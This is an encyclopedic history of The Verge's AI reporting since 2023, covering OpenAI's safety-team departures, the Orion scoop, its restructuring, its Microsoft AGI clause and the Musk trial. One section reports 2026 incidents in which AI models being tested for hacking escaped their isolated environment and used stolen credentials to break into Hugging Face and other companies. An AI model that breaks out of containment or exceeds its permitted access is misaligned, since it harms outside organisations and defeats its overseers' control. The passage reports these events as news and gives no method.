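# The Verge's AI reporting after 2023: Kylie Robison, Hayden Field and their coverage of the AI labs

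## The reporters, their editors and the site's owners

The Verge is an American technology news site that former writers and editors from the gadget site Engadget launched in November 2011. It publishes news, product reviews, features, investigations, videos and podcasts, and its "About" page describes its subject as "technology and how it makes us feel". Kylie Robison led its coverage of artificial intelligence from May 2024 until about March 2025, and Hayden Field has led it since June 2025. Both spent much of that time covering the AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The most relevant labs here are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

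A beat is a journalist's standing assignment. A reporter on the lab beat covers the AI labs as institutions, reporting on who works there, who leaves, what the leadership is planning and what people inside are fighting about. Companies seldom announce their internal disputes, so a reporter learns of them from employees, former employees, investors, documents or another outlet that reported them first.

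When judging this work, it therefore matters whether a report is first-hand or a follow-up. First-hand reports rest on the reporter's own sources, documents or interviews, while follow-up reports rest on public statements or another outlet's findings. An article on Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 that works from his public posts is a follow-up report, even if it appears quickly and its analysis is sharp. Many articles mix the two, adding a new quotation or an internal memo to a story that someone else broke. Follow-up reports are useful to readers, but they are little evidence of a reporter's access, and the credit or blame for the underlying fact belongs to whoever found it.

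### Robison and Field

Robison joined The Verge on 6 May 2024 from Fortune, where she had been senior technology reporter. Before that she had worked at Business Insider. Chris Roush, in *The Verge hires Robison to cover artificial intelligence*, noted that she regularly broke news about Twitter/X and had written a recent Fortune cover story on OpenAI. Roush runs Talking Biz News, a trade site that tracks journalists' job moves and is the source for most of the dates in this history.

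Robison stayed at The Verge for a little under eleven months. On 30 September 2025, Roush (2025) reported in *Senior correspondent Robison departs Wired* that she had left Wired after joining it "six months ago", which puts her move from The Verge at about the end of March. She then wrote for her own site, KylieBytes.com. By 10 December she had joined Core Memory, the science and technology outlet run by the journalist Ashlee Vance, which Roush (2025) called Core Media in *Robison joins Vance’s Core Media*. Core Memory's biography of her, *Kylie Robison*, lists among her subjects drones, a shortage of actuators and OpenAI's restructuring, which was one of the main stories of her old beat.

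On 2 June 2025, Roush (2025) announced in *The Verge hires Field as senior AI reporter* that Field was joining from CNBC. There she had covered xAI's fundraising, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI companies including OpenAI, and complaints among OpenAI employees about donating their equity as the company's valuation climbed. According to a biography that SABEW, an association of business journalists, carried for its 2026 conference, she has covered AI for six years, so she began well before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

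The Verge had no AI lead for about two months between Robison and Field. The figure is approximate because Roush's "six months" may be a round number. The timing was awkward because OpenAI changed its restructuring plan in May 2025, during the gap, and others in the newsroom had to cover it.

Both women had the title of senior AI reporter, but The Verge described their jobs differently. Robison was to cover "the people and companies shaping the future of AI", how consumers and creators use the technology, and how it changes the world. Her job description named no companies and said she would work closely with the policy and tech teams. Field's named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple, "and others", and included how regulators respond. Hiring notices also promote the employer, so their wording is limited evidence. Still, editor-in-chief Nilay Patel told readers to expect first-hand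 reporting from both when he praised Robison's "ability to break news" and Field's "deep sourcing".

### The newsroom around the post

Patel, one of the site's founding editors, has run it since 2014 and also hosts *Decoder*, a podcast on which he interviews executives. Under him, AI coverage is spread across desks. A December 2025 copy of the masthead lists desks for tech, reviews, features, policy, transportation, science and entertainment, but none for AI. Field is one of four people under Policy, with senior tech and policy editor Adi Robertson and reporters Lauren Feiner and Gaby Del Valle. The Tech desk includes Robert Hart and Elissa Welle, who are AI Fellows, and Alex Heath, a contributing writer who was an editor on the staff before he launched his own publication, Sources.

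A masthead shows where people are placed but little about who assigns their work. Still, the placement fits the June 2025 job description, which mentions regulators, and suggests that The Verge treats the labs as a political subject at least as much as a technical one. It also means that, on paper, the lab beat had one full staff position. Readers of the site's coverage of OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore expect bylines besides Field's, including some from people who mainly work on other subjects.

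The Verge's chief prize for AI reporting is an Online Journalism Award, which it won in September 2026 for "The invisible labor of AI". The award was in the category "Topical Reporting: Artificial Intelligence", for medium-sized newsrooms. Aspen Digital (2026), which gave the award together with the Online News Association, considered work produced between 3 April 2025 and 30 March 2026, a period that includes most of Field's first year. The Verge shared the prize with Hearst Connecticut Media Group, which had entered a series on teenagers and chatbot relationships. Judging by its title, The Verge's entry is about the people whose work goes into AI systems rather than boardrooms and resignations. It is good evidence that The Verge can do serious AI journalism, but rather weak evidence about its sourcing inside the labs.

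### Who may speak without a name

Coverage of this kind depends on unnamed sources, and The Verge has unusually explicit rules about them. "On background" is an agreement that a reporter may use what a source says without naming the source. Company press officers like the arrangement. In November 2021 Patel announced that the site would limit it. He argued, as quoted by Talking Biz News, that companies used background to put their view to the media "without being accountable for it", while journalists had to write as though they "magically know things". *On ‘on background’*, a 2021 thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, dates the announcement to 10 November and quotes Patel's complaint that big technology companies employ staff who "routinely push the boundaries of acceptable sourcing". In one of his examples, according to an excerpt in the blog post *On “On Background”* (2021), a press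 officer emailed a link to the company's own website "on background". In another, a company would not discuss a controversial privacy policy on the record.

Under The Verge's *Ethics Statement*, as it stood in a December 2025 copy, conversations with reporters are on the record by default. A corporate spokesperson who wants to speak on background must ask each time, and the reporter must agree; an email that opens with "on background" does not bind the reporter. If the reporter agrees, the article may use a label such as "company spokesperson", but it may never call a press officer speaking in an official capacity "a source familiar". Going off the record also requires agreement, which the site does not readily give to people speaking for a company. The reporter may not use off-the-record information unless it can be sourced another way.

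The ban on "a source familiar" is the most useful part of the policy for readers of lab coverage. At an outlet without such a rule, that phrase can hide the company's own communications department, so an apparent leak may be a company announcement. The Verge's policy prevents this if the staff follow it, though nobody outside the newsroom can check who a given phrase refers to. The rule covers people acting in an official capacity, so an executive who confides in a reporter privately may fall outside it. Ordinary employees can still get confidentiality, which they need if they risk their jobs by talking.

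Other clauses bar staff from accepting gifts or paid travel from companies they cover, letting those companies review a story before publication, or buying shares in the technology sector, although Vox Media's retirement funds may hold such shares. Contributors, including Heath, must disclose every potential conflict of interest in every story.

### The contract with OpenAI

On 29 May 2024, three weeks after Robison started, Vox Media signed a deal with OpenAI, the most important company on her beat. Vox Media then owned The Verge, Vox, New York Magazine, Eater and other publications. OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024) describes the deal as a broad strategic partnership and names The Verge among the publications.

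OpenAI got Vox Media's archives to improve its technology and could use current articles in ChatGPT's answers. In exchange, Vox Media's publications got attribution and links, and the company could use OpenAI's models for a shopping tool at The Strategist, its product-recommendation site, and for Forte, its ad-targeting system. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) adds that the agreement ran for several years and that the archive licence covered model training. The companies did not disclose a price, but Axios thought it "safe to assume" that OpenAI was paying, since it had paid in earlier, similar deals.

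The conflict of interest is real but common. The Atlantic signed a similar deal on the same day, and News Corp, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, had signed one the week before. The New York Times had instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming billions in damages. By the middle of 2024, several of the newsrooms competing for stories about OpenAI belonged to companies that were either selling to it or suing it. The Verge's position was no worse than the Journal's, and a publisher suing OpenAI also has a stake in the story.

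The Verge's *Ethics Statement* says that a separate sales team deals with advertisers, who have no bearing on coverage, and promises to remind readers of major investors when the site writes about their business. It has no clause for OpenAI's role in this contract, as a customer for articles and a supplier of software. Whether a particular article discloses the deal therefore depends on editors' practice, or on the wider Vox Media guidelines that the site also follows. The deal alone is no evidence that anyone softened a story, but it is a reason to look more closely at how the site handled OpenAI's denials and at whether it pursued damaging stories itself or left them to others.

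### The sale

Vox Media broke up in May 2026. James Murdoch's holding company, Lupa Systems, agreed to buy New York Magazine, the Vox website and the Vox Media podcast network, which Vox Media called its fastest-growing business in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Awful Announcing reported that chief executive Jim Bankoff told employees the remaining titles, including The Verge, would form an independent company under Ryan Pauley, another Vox Media executive.

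Oliver Darcy, who writes the media newsletter Status, reported that Patel had spent that week meeting investors in search of a buyer who would be "a good steward" of the site. *The Verge's Patel is seeking a buyer* (Roush, 2026) brought the story to a wider public. It rests on Darcy's sources alone. A Vox Media spokesperson did not comment, and Darcy could not establish whom Patel had met. Bankoff, however, had written in a memo that there were "no plans to separate" the remaining titles. Adweek meanwhile reported that Jay Penske, whose company publishes Variety, Rolling Stone and The Hollywood Reporter, wanted all of them or none.

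On 18 June 2026 Penske's company, Penske Media, announced a deal for The Verge, Eater, SB Nation and several other titles, which will join its existing publications in a new subsidiary called PMX. Penske Media had invested $100 million in Vox Media in 2023 for a 20% stake, the largest of any shareholder, according to AdExchanger. It did not disclose what it paid in the new deal, whereas Murdoch had spent $300 million on his half. Existing Vox Media shareholders keep a minority interest in PMX.

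It is unclear when, or even whether, the purchase closed. In June Penske Media Corporation said only that it had "agreed to acquire" the titles, although Knapp (2026), in *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*, wrote as if the deal were done. Lupa Systems announced in July that it had completed its own purchase. In October Guaglione (2026), in *The Verge switches up its audience team to prepare for Google Zero*, still called The Verge "Vox Media-owned". This is weak evidence of a delay, because the Vox Media name has belonged since July to Murdoch's new company, which did not buy The Verge, and Guaglione may have used the phrase out of habit. PMX is operating. On 16 November Roush (2026), in *Starker named new president of Sportico parent*, reported that it had hired Matt Starker as president, the post that Penske had announced for Pauley five months earlier.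 Roush did not mention Pauley or The Verge.

It is unclear whether The Verge's present owner has any agreement with OpenAI. Penske's purchase included Forte, the advertising system that Vox Media meant to improve with OpenAI's technology, and Murdoch bought The Strategist and its shopping tool. Neither buyer mentioned the OpenAI contract when announcing its deal.

The Verge also began charging for some of its work in December 2024, at $7 a month or $50 a year. Guaglione says the audience team has since shifted its focus from search traffic to loyal, direct readers, in preparation for "Google Zero", the point at which Google's search engine stops sending visitors to publishers. An analyst now works with the editors to identify which articles and headlines hold the attention of subscribers, registered users and anonymous visitors. Exclusive reporting is worth more to a business seeking loyal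 readers than a quick rewrite of someone else's scoop. Besides the OpenAI contract, the site has a commercial tie to Google, which sends it search traffic and owns one of the labs Field covers.

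## OpenAI in 2024: the safety departures and a disputed report

Robison was in her second week at The Verge when OpenAI lost both leaders of its main long-term safety team. On 14 May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who ran the team with him, posted "I resigned" on X the next day without elaborating, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. On 17 May Wired reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, and Leike explained his resignation in a long thread, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

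OpenAI had formed the group, called the superalignment team, in July 2023. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and "super" referred to systems more capable than people. OpenAI said the team would look for ways to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us" and keep them "from going rogue", in wording that CNBC quoted in October 2024. Nobody had built such a system, so the team was working on a problem that OpenAI expected to face later, while the company also had products to ship.

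Sutskever's exit was also news because he was one of four board members who had voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. He gave Altman the news himself. The board soon reinstated Altman, and Sutskever said he regretted his part. He then made few public appearances, and people outside the company spent months guessing whether he still worked there.

### Robison's article of 17 May

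Robison's article that day, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*, drew mostly on Leike's posts. She quoted the line about shiny products twice. She also reported his long-running disagreement with OpenAI's leadership over "core priorities", his complaint that the team could not get the computing power it needed for "crucial" research, and his call to get "incredibly serious about the implications of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). She credited Wired with the news that the team no longer existed.

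The Verge had also reported earlier in the week that John Schulman, another co-founder, would take over Leike's responsibilities. Robison did not say whether the site had uncovered this or OpenAI had announced it, so it is hard to count as a scoop.

Robison mostly added interpretation. She presented the resignation as a sign of a "growing rift" between people racing to build AGI, people running consumer products such as ChatGPT, and people worried about where it was all heading. That reading was reasonable, but the evidence for it that day was thin: Leike's thread, the failed attempt to remove Altman and Sutskever's departure. Sutskever's farewell was evidence against a rift, since he said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’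 over AI safety*. Robison mentioned his departure but left that statement out.

Her description of the team was also slightly inaccurate. She wrote that it worked on safety as OpenAI developed AI that can "reason like a human", but the company had set up the superalignment team for systems much smarter than humans. People can check the work of a system about as clever as they are, and the team existed because this checking may fail when the system is much smarter.

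Robison's Friday article gave only Leike's version. She included no statement from OpenAI and did not say whether she had asked for one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later answered Leike in a joint post on X, which The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called "lengthy but ultimately vague".

Taken as a follow-up report, the article is decent work: Robison was quick and gave Wired its due.

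### What other outlets found that day

Other newsrooms' coverage was mostly similar. Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article, published just after noon in New York, also consisted of Leike's posts and background on the board crisis, with no reply from OpenAI. It credited Bloomberg, not Wired, with the news that the team had ended, and added that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research, which Robison did not mention. The Associated Press story, which SecurityWeek ran as *A Former OpenAI Leader Says Safety Has ‘Taken a Backseat’*, gave Leike's last day as Thursday and named Jakub Pachocki as the new chief scientist. It quoted Altman praising Pachocki but did not quote anyone responding to Leike.

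Field, then at CNBC, went further in *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks* (2024) by citing her own source. The source confirmed, on condition of anonymity, that OpenAI had disbanded the team and was moving some of its members to several other teams. Field credited Wired with reporting the news first. Confirming a published story is a modest achievement, but she gave CNBC's readers information they could not get from X. Robison reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team "altogether", which is true of the team but could suggest that everyone on it had stopped doing safety work.

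The most important reporting of the day was Kelsey Piper's, at The Verge's sister site Vox. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) described the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff, which she had seen. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms after signing, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was "likely worth millions of dollars" according to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison copied onto his blog. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, traces the practice back to at least 2019 and credits its discovery to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, refused to sign and took the details to Piper.

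OpenAI's position shifted within a day. On Friday night the company told Piper it would not take equity from people who declined to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality". *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, another forum post, quotes her as saying that several former employees told her it would be a big change. On Saturday Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity but that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. He called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai" and said he had not known. Piper then obtained internal documents and published a second story, which the technology blog Pixel Envy summarised in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

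Piper's discovery also changes how to read the articles by Robison, Goldman and Kahn, and the AP, which all worked from what departing employees chose to post in public. For years, OpenAI's contracts had given those employees a strong financial reason not to post criticism. Silence from the others who left was therefore poor evidence that they were content. A reporter could learn about the contract terms only from a document or from someone willing to risk the money.

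### The rest of the year

On 28 May OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards, as Fortune (2024) reported. A week later a group that included Kokotajlo complained publicly in the New York Times about restrictive exit terms and a company putting growth first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there". Fortune also reported that the superalignment team had never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power it was promised, which supported Leike's complaint with evidence beyond his own account.

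Schulman left for Anthropic in August, so The Verge's May report on who would take over Leike's work was out of date within three months. Later that month, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Kokotajlo had told her about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. These figures are one former employee's estimate, and he was already a public critic. OpenAI's reply, which Goldman added the next day, did not dispute them. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

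Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September with two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph. Their exits are only loosely related to the safety departures, since Murati ran OpenAI's technology, not its safety work, and the company was also planning to become a for-profit business at the time. Miles Brundage's resignation in October is more closely related. He led a team advising on how ready OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI, and OpenAI broke up his team. The company told CNBC that it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

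Vox and Fortune supplied the documents and numbers that turned a string of resignations into a story about OpenAI's priorities. But Robison had suggested a "growing rift" on the first day, and most of what followed supports her. OpenAI set up a mission alignment team just after Murati left and later disbanded it too, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. By 2026 it had also broken up the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

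There are reasons not to read too much into these changes. OpenAI described the end of the mission alignment team as routine reorganisation. The Next Web points out that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, so spreading the work around might help. Kokotajlo said some of the superalignment researchers who stayed could continue similar projects elsewhere in the company. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought fears of runaway AI were overblown, and if they were right, OpenAI had lost less than the headlines implied. Kokotajlo's headcount is harder to explain away than the reorganisations, because a company can keep work going when it moves people between teams, but about half of the people he counted had left.

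### The Orion report

On 24 October 2024 Robison and her colleague Tom Warren published a scoop in The Verge, *OpenAI plans to release its next big AI model by December* (2024), about a model code-named Orion that people inside OpenAI saw as the successor to GPT-4. Robison and Warren reported that OpenAI would first give access to companies it worked closely with, so that they could build their own products on it, rather than release it straight into ChatGPT. They also reported that Microsoft engineers were preparing to host Orion as early as November. OpenAI and Microsoft declined to comment.

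The sourcing was first-hand but narrow. Robison and Warren attributed the plan for partner companies to "a source familiar with the plan" and the Microsoft preparations to another source. They wrote only that The Verge "has learned" the December date. A source also told The Verge that OpenAI researchers had held a happy hour in September to celebrate the end of Orion's training. The reporters connected this with a post in which Altman looked forward to the "winter constellations" rising. They then asked ChatGPT what Altman meant, and it answered Orion, wrongly adding that the letters of a phrase could be rearranged to spell the name. ChatGPT's guess is not evidence of what Altman meant.

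Altman called the report "fake news" and promised "plenty of great stuff". An OpenAI spokesperson was more precise, telling TechCrunch by email, "We don't have plans to release a model code-named Orion this year." Boet quoted the email in *OpenAI Says It Won't Release a Model Called Orion This Year*. Indie Hackers, a site for people who run small online businesses, concluded that no one could know who was telling the truth.

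Altman's denial could apply to the whole report or to one detail. The spokesperson denied only that OpenAI would release a model under that code name in 2024, and did not address the claims that Orion existed, that OpenAI had finished training it and that Microsoft was preparing to host it. The spokesperson's denial could also be true if OpenAI had recently changed its plans, and a company can make this kind of denial true by delaying the release.

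Even so, the release date was the main news, and the reporters got it wrong, or at least stated it too firmly. They warned in the body of the article that the plan "could slip", but they put December in the headline. OpenAI then ruled out a 2024 release on the record. The other claims are undisputed but not confirmed. The report is decent evidence that Robison and Warren were talking to people who knew about an unannounced model, but it was a poor guide to when anyone could use it.

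To The Verge's credit, the reporters recorded, unlike in May, that they had contacted OpenAI before publishing, and the company chose to speak only afterwards. The report also appeared five months after Vox Media signed its contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI's chief executive attacked it in public. One article cannot rule out softer coverage elsewhere, but the contract evidently did not stop Robison from publishing things that OpenAI wanted kept quiet.

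### The safety researchers in 2026

Two years later, on 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, disclosed that an automated agent had broken into some of its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own, according to a timeline by Willison (2026). OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in what was meant to be an isolated environment. The models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find information that would help with the test. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in the AP's *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, called it a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned about rogue AI for years.

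The Verge's early coverage came from Robert Hart, one of its AI fellows. In July he wrote *We’re running out of reasons to ignore AI safety*, which quotes Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI calling the break-in "a visceral example of how misaligned AI could cause harm". Hart followed it in August with a newsletter, *Rogue AI aren’t science fiction anymore*. By then Anthropic had found that its models had hacked three other companies, and Meta had reported a similar escape. Several researchers told Hart they felt somewhat vindicated. Critics had long objected that none of the feared events had happened, and Hart thought that objection was "getting harder to sustain".

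Field's long feature, *Inside the suddenly explosive world of AI safety* (2026), came out in September with the subheading "Researchers warned AI would go rogue. This is only the beginning." The article's web address lists METR and Redwood Research alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. METR and Redwood are independent research groups that had just investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Platformer, OpenAI gave two METR researchers and one from Redwood access to information about the attack for six days, and they produced a 91-page report.

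Robison had only a few hours and a thread on X to work from when she wrote about Leike, while Field covered a whole area of research after weeks of disclosures and a detailed outside investigation. In September 2026 The Verge introduced the researchers as people whose warning had come true, whereas its May 2024 story was about a quarrel at work and presented them as unhappy employees "raising concerns about the potential dangers" of systems that did not exist.

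That is mostly fair, though the line under Field's headline simplifies the facts. OpenAI had told the models to attempt "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" and had loosened their safeguards for the purpose, so they were supposed to hack, but nobody had asked them to escape or to target a real company. Hart noted that many of the summer's incidents were fairly mundane, with unreleased models running in test environments that outside contractors had failed to secure. He also observed that disclosing such incidents does a company no harm when they show how capable its models are. "This is only the beginning" is a forecast that one summer's incidents cannot settle. The claim about the warning is better supported, since OpenAI founded the superalignment team in 2023 to keep AI "from going rogue".

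## OpenAI's restructuring and the Musk trial, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. If OpenAI built AGI and the profits became enormous, the nonprofit would receive most of them.

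In 2024 OpenAI began planning to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public mission as well as its shareholders' interests. Under the version it announced that December, the business would eventually have controlled its own operations, as Shibu (2025) noted in *‘Our Mission Remains the Same’*. Investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap, and if they didn't get them, OpenAI might have had to pay back $26.6 billion, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

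### Robison's essay of September 2024

The week Murati resigned, Robison argued in *OpenAI was a research lab — now it’s just another tech company* (2024) that people who invest at least $250 million each expect returns, and that chasing those returns would change OpenAI. A company that needs revenue has less room than a research lab to delay a product or be "more conservative about safety". She concluded that OpenAI was becoming "a conventional tech company under the control of one powerful executive", meaning Altman, and that its founders had built it to avoid this.

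Robison's essay made an argument using facts that mostly came from competitors, whom she credited. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was considering becoming a public benefit corporation and that investors planned to give Altman a 7% stake, an idea he called "ludicrous". The Washington Post had a source who described a launch party for the GPT-4o model before anyone knew whether it was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal had reported that safety staff worked 20-hour days on the same model. Murati declined to speak to The Verge, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed Robison to comments the company had already given CNBC.

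The thesis has held up fairly well. Emails disclosed in court in 2026 show that Brockman and Sutskever worried in 2017 about any one person gaining "absolute control" of AGI, though they mainly had Musk in mind. But the same emails show the founders negotiating over shares in a for-profit company less than two years after they started the nonprofit, so the pure research lab in Robison's headline did not last long, if it ever existed. She also relayed reports that the nonprofit would lose control. That was the plan at the time, but it did not formally happen.

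### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge after all (OpenAI, 2025). Board chairman Bret Taylor said the decision followed talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the restructuring. In April a group of former employees, academics and civic leaders had warned both officials in a letter that the plan would remove the safeguards on OpenAI's original purpose (ProMarket, 2025).

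The Verge had no senior AI reporter that spring. Its article, *OpenAI abandons plan to be controlled by for-profit board* (2025), drew on OpenAI's blog post and on spokesperson Steve Sharpe, who told the site that investors and employees would own regular stock with no limit on how much it could gain. The first version, marked as developing, described the old cap as applying "after AGI is declared". The fuller article dropped that phrase and gave the 100-fold limit.

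In an aside, the article misleadingly called the nonprofit's board "the same one that briefly fired CEO Sam Altman". It was the same body, but Robison had written eight months earlier that nearly all the directors from that time had resigned and that Altman had joined the board. A reader could have trusted the board for once standing up to Altman without knowing that most of those directors had left.

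The headline also emphasised the part of the announcement that flattered OpenAI. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* called the announcement only "an apparent victory" for the plan's opponents, because the profit caps were being removed. Obsolete later complained that the media had presented a huge win when little had changed. That complaint applies to The Verge's headline, although the article did mention the uncapped shares. Investors seem to have read the announcement much as Obsolete did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025), SoftBank stood by its commitment of up to $30 billion, which suggests that it cared more about the cap than about who controlled the board.

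### The completed deal

The two attorneys general conditionally approved the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft, which could also have blocked the deal, received a stake worth $135 billion. The nonprofit now has a large asset even if OpenAI does only moderately well, but it gave up its claim to nearly all the profit if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders talked about.

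Obsolete covered this deal in far more legal depth than The Verge. It obtained and published the new company's charter and went through the attorneys general's conditions. The nonprofit alone may appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee can halt the release of a model.

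Obsolete then examined how much these powers mattered in practice. The two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits only on the nonprofit's, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves if they used their power to dismiss the company's directors. California required a majority of independent directors, and Obsolete argued that four of the eight plausibly did not qualify. Altman was an employee, and the other three ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to gain from its sales.

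Obsolete is openly hostile to the restructuring and gives critics much more space than defenders. Fortune (2025) reported one part of OpenAI's answer, a $25 billion commitment from the nonprofit to health and to helping society withstand disruption from AI. But Obsolete also graded its May predictions and marked one false, because the nonprofit got more than the "tens of billions" Obsolete had expected. It also explained what the nonprofit could still do.

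### Field and the AGI clause

Field chose a different part of the deal. On 29 October, in *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* (2025), she examined the contract between the two companies. In 2019 Microsoft had gained rights to OpenAI's technology, but only until OpenAI achieved AGI. An AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", in the wording that Fortune (2024) quoted. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. The new contract changed several things:

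- If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent panel of experts must verify the claim.
- Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that come after AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, including confidential methods, end in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first.
- Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's technology to get there before anyone has declared AGI, limits on computing power apply.
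- Microsoft gets no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

Field argued that Microsoft had now entered the race with access to OpenAI's secrets, and that this would speed up progress toward a finish line nobody could define. She thought a panel made sense because markets would react if a company claimed to have reached that point, so the claim should be checked. But she asked who would choose the experts. Neither company had said, and OpenAI declined to tell The Verge.

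The companies' own statements support her on the definition. Altman said on a livestream that the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded", and he preferred to talk about building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder pointed out that he had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, two months before he signed a contract that relied on it.

The second half of her headline is harder to defend. A declaration of AGI could have cut off Microsoft's access under the 2019 terms, but under the new ones Microsoft would lose its access to research and keep the models and products for years, so less depended on the declaration. Field reported both facts without drawing that conclusion. She also ended by saying that OpenAI would have to satisfy Microsoft with a definition of AGI, although the terms she had quoted left that decision to the panel. Her point about the race is stronger,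 because the contract did allow Microsoft to compete.

The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge reached the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. Both companies gave up the clause quickly, which is decent evidence for Field's view that it was a problem.

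A leaked memo had given readers some warning. Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote to staff on 12 April that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", because many of those customers bought their AI through Amazon. The Verge published the memo under Field's byline as *Read OpenAI’s latest internal memo about beating the competition — including Anthropic*, as listed on her author page at The Verge (2026). Other outlets had the memo too. Quartz credited CNBC with having seen it, and Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) quoted it on 13 April. Publishing a memo still helps readers judge whether reporters quoted it fairly. Dresser was a sales chief rallying her staff, so the memo is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted employees to believe but poor evidence about Anthropic.

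### Musk v. Altman

The trial in Musk's lawsuit opened in Oakland on the day the AGI clause ended. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching OpenAI's charitable trust and enriching themselves at his expense, and he wanted Altman removed. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

*All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running article by Field and Adi Robertson, listed the exhibits as they came out and marked the important ones with asterisks. It is some of The Verge's most useful work on OpenAI because it includes evidence that hurts both sides. In December 2016 Musk wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", which is hard to reconcile with a lawsuit about abandoning the nonprofit. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgements. In 2022 Musk called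 OpenAI's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch", and Altman replied that he agreed it "feels bad".

The list contains errors made in haste. Two of Altman's messages, an email proposing five people to govern the lab and a 2018 message about investment terms, each appear under two exhibit numbers. One entry describes Altman negotiating a donation of computing power "from OpenAI", but the rest of the exchange shows that the donor was Microsoft. These errors matter little because readers can look up the exhibits by number. A larger limitation is that lawyers chose the exhibits to win a case, so the exhibits give only a partial history, even if the list includes all of them.

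Sutskever's evidence was the most damaging to Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioning him under oath on 1 October 2025 about a memo he had written before the board fired Altman. Reuters reported that Sutskever confirmed in court the following May that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Field's later account describes the memo's contents accurately but is slightly slanted, because she wrote that he had spent more than a year "architecting" Altman's removal and left out his testimony that the board had asked him for the memo.

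On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The verdict form covered only the statute of limitations, according to The Decoder (2026), so the jury never ruled on the substance of the claims. The Decoder also reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. OpenAI stayed on course for a stock market listing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

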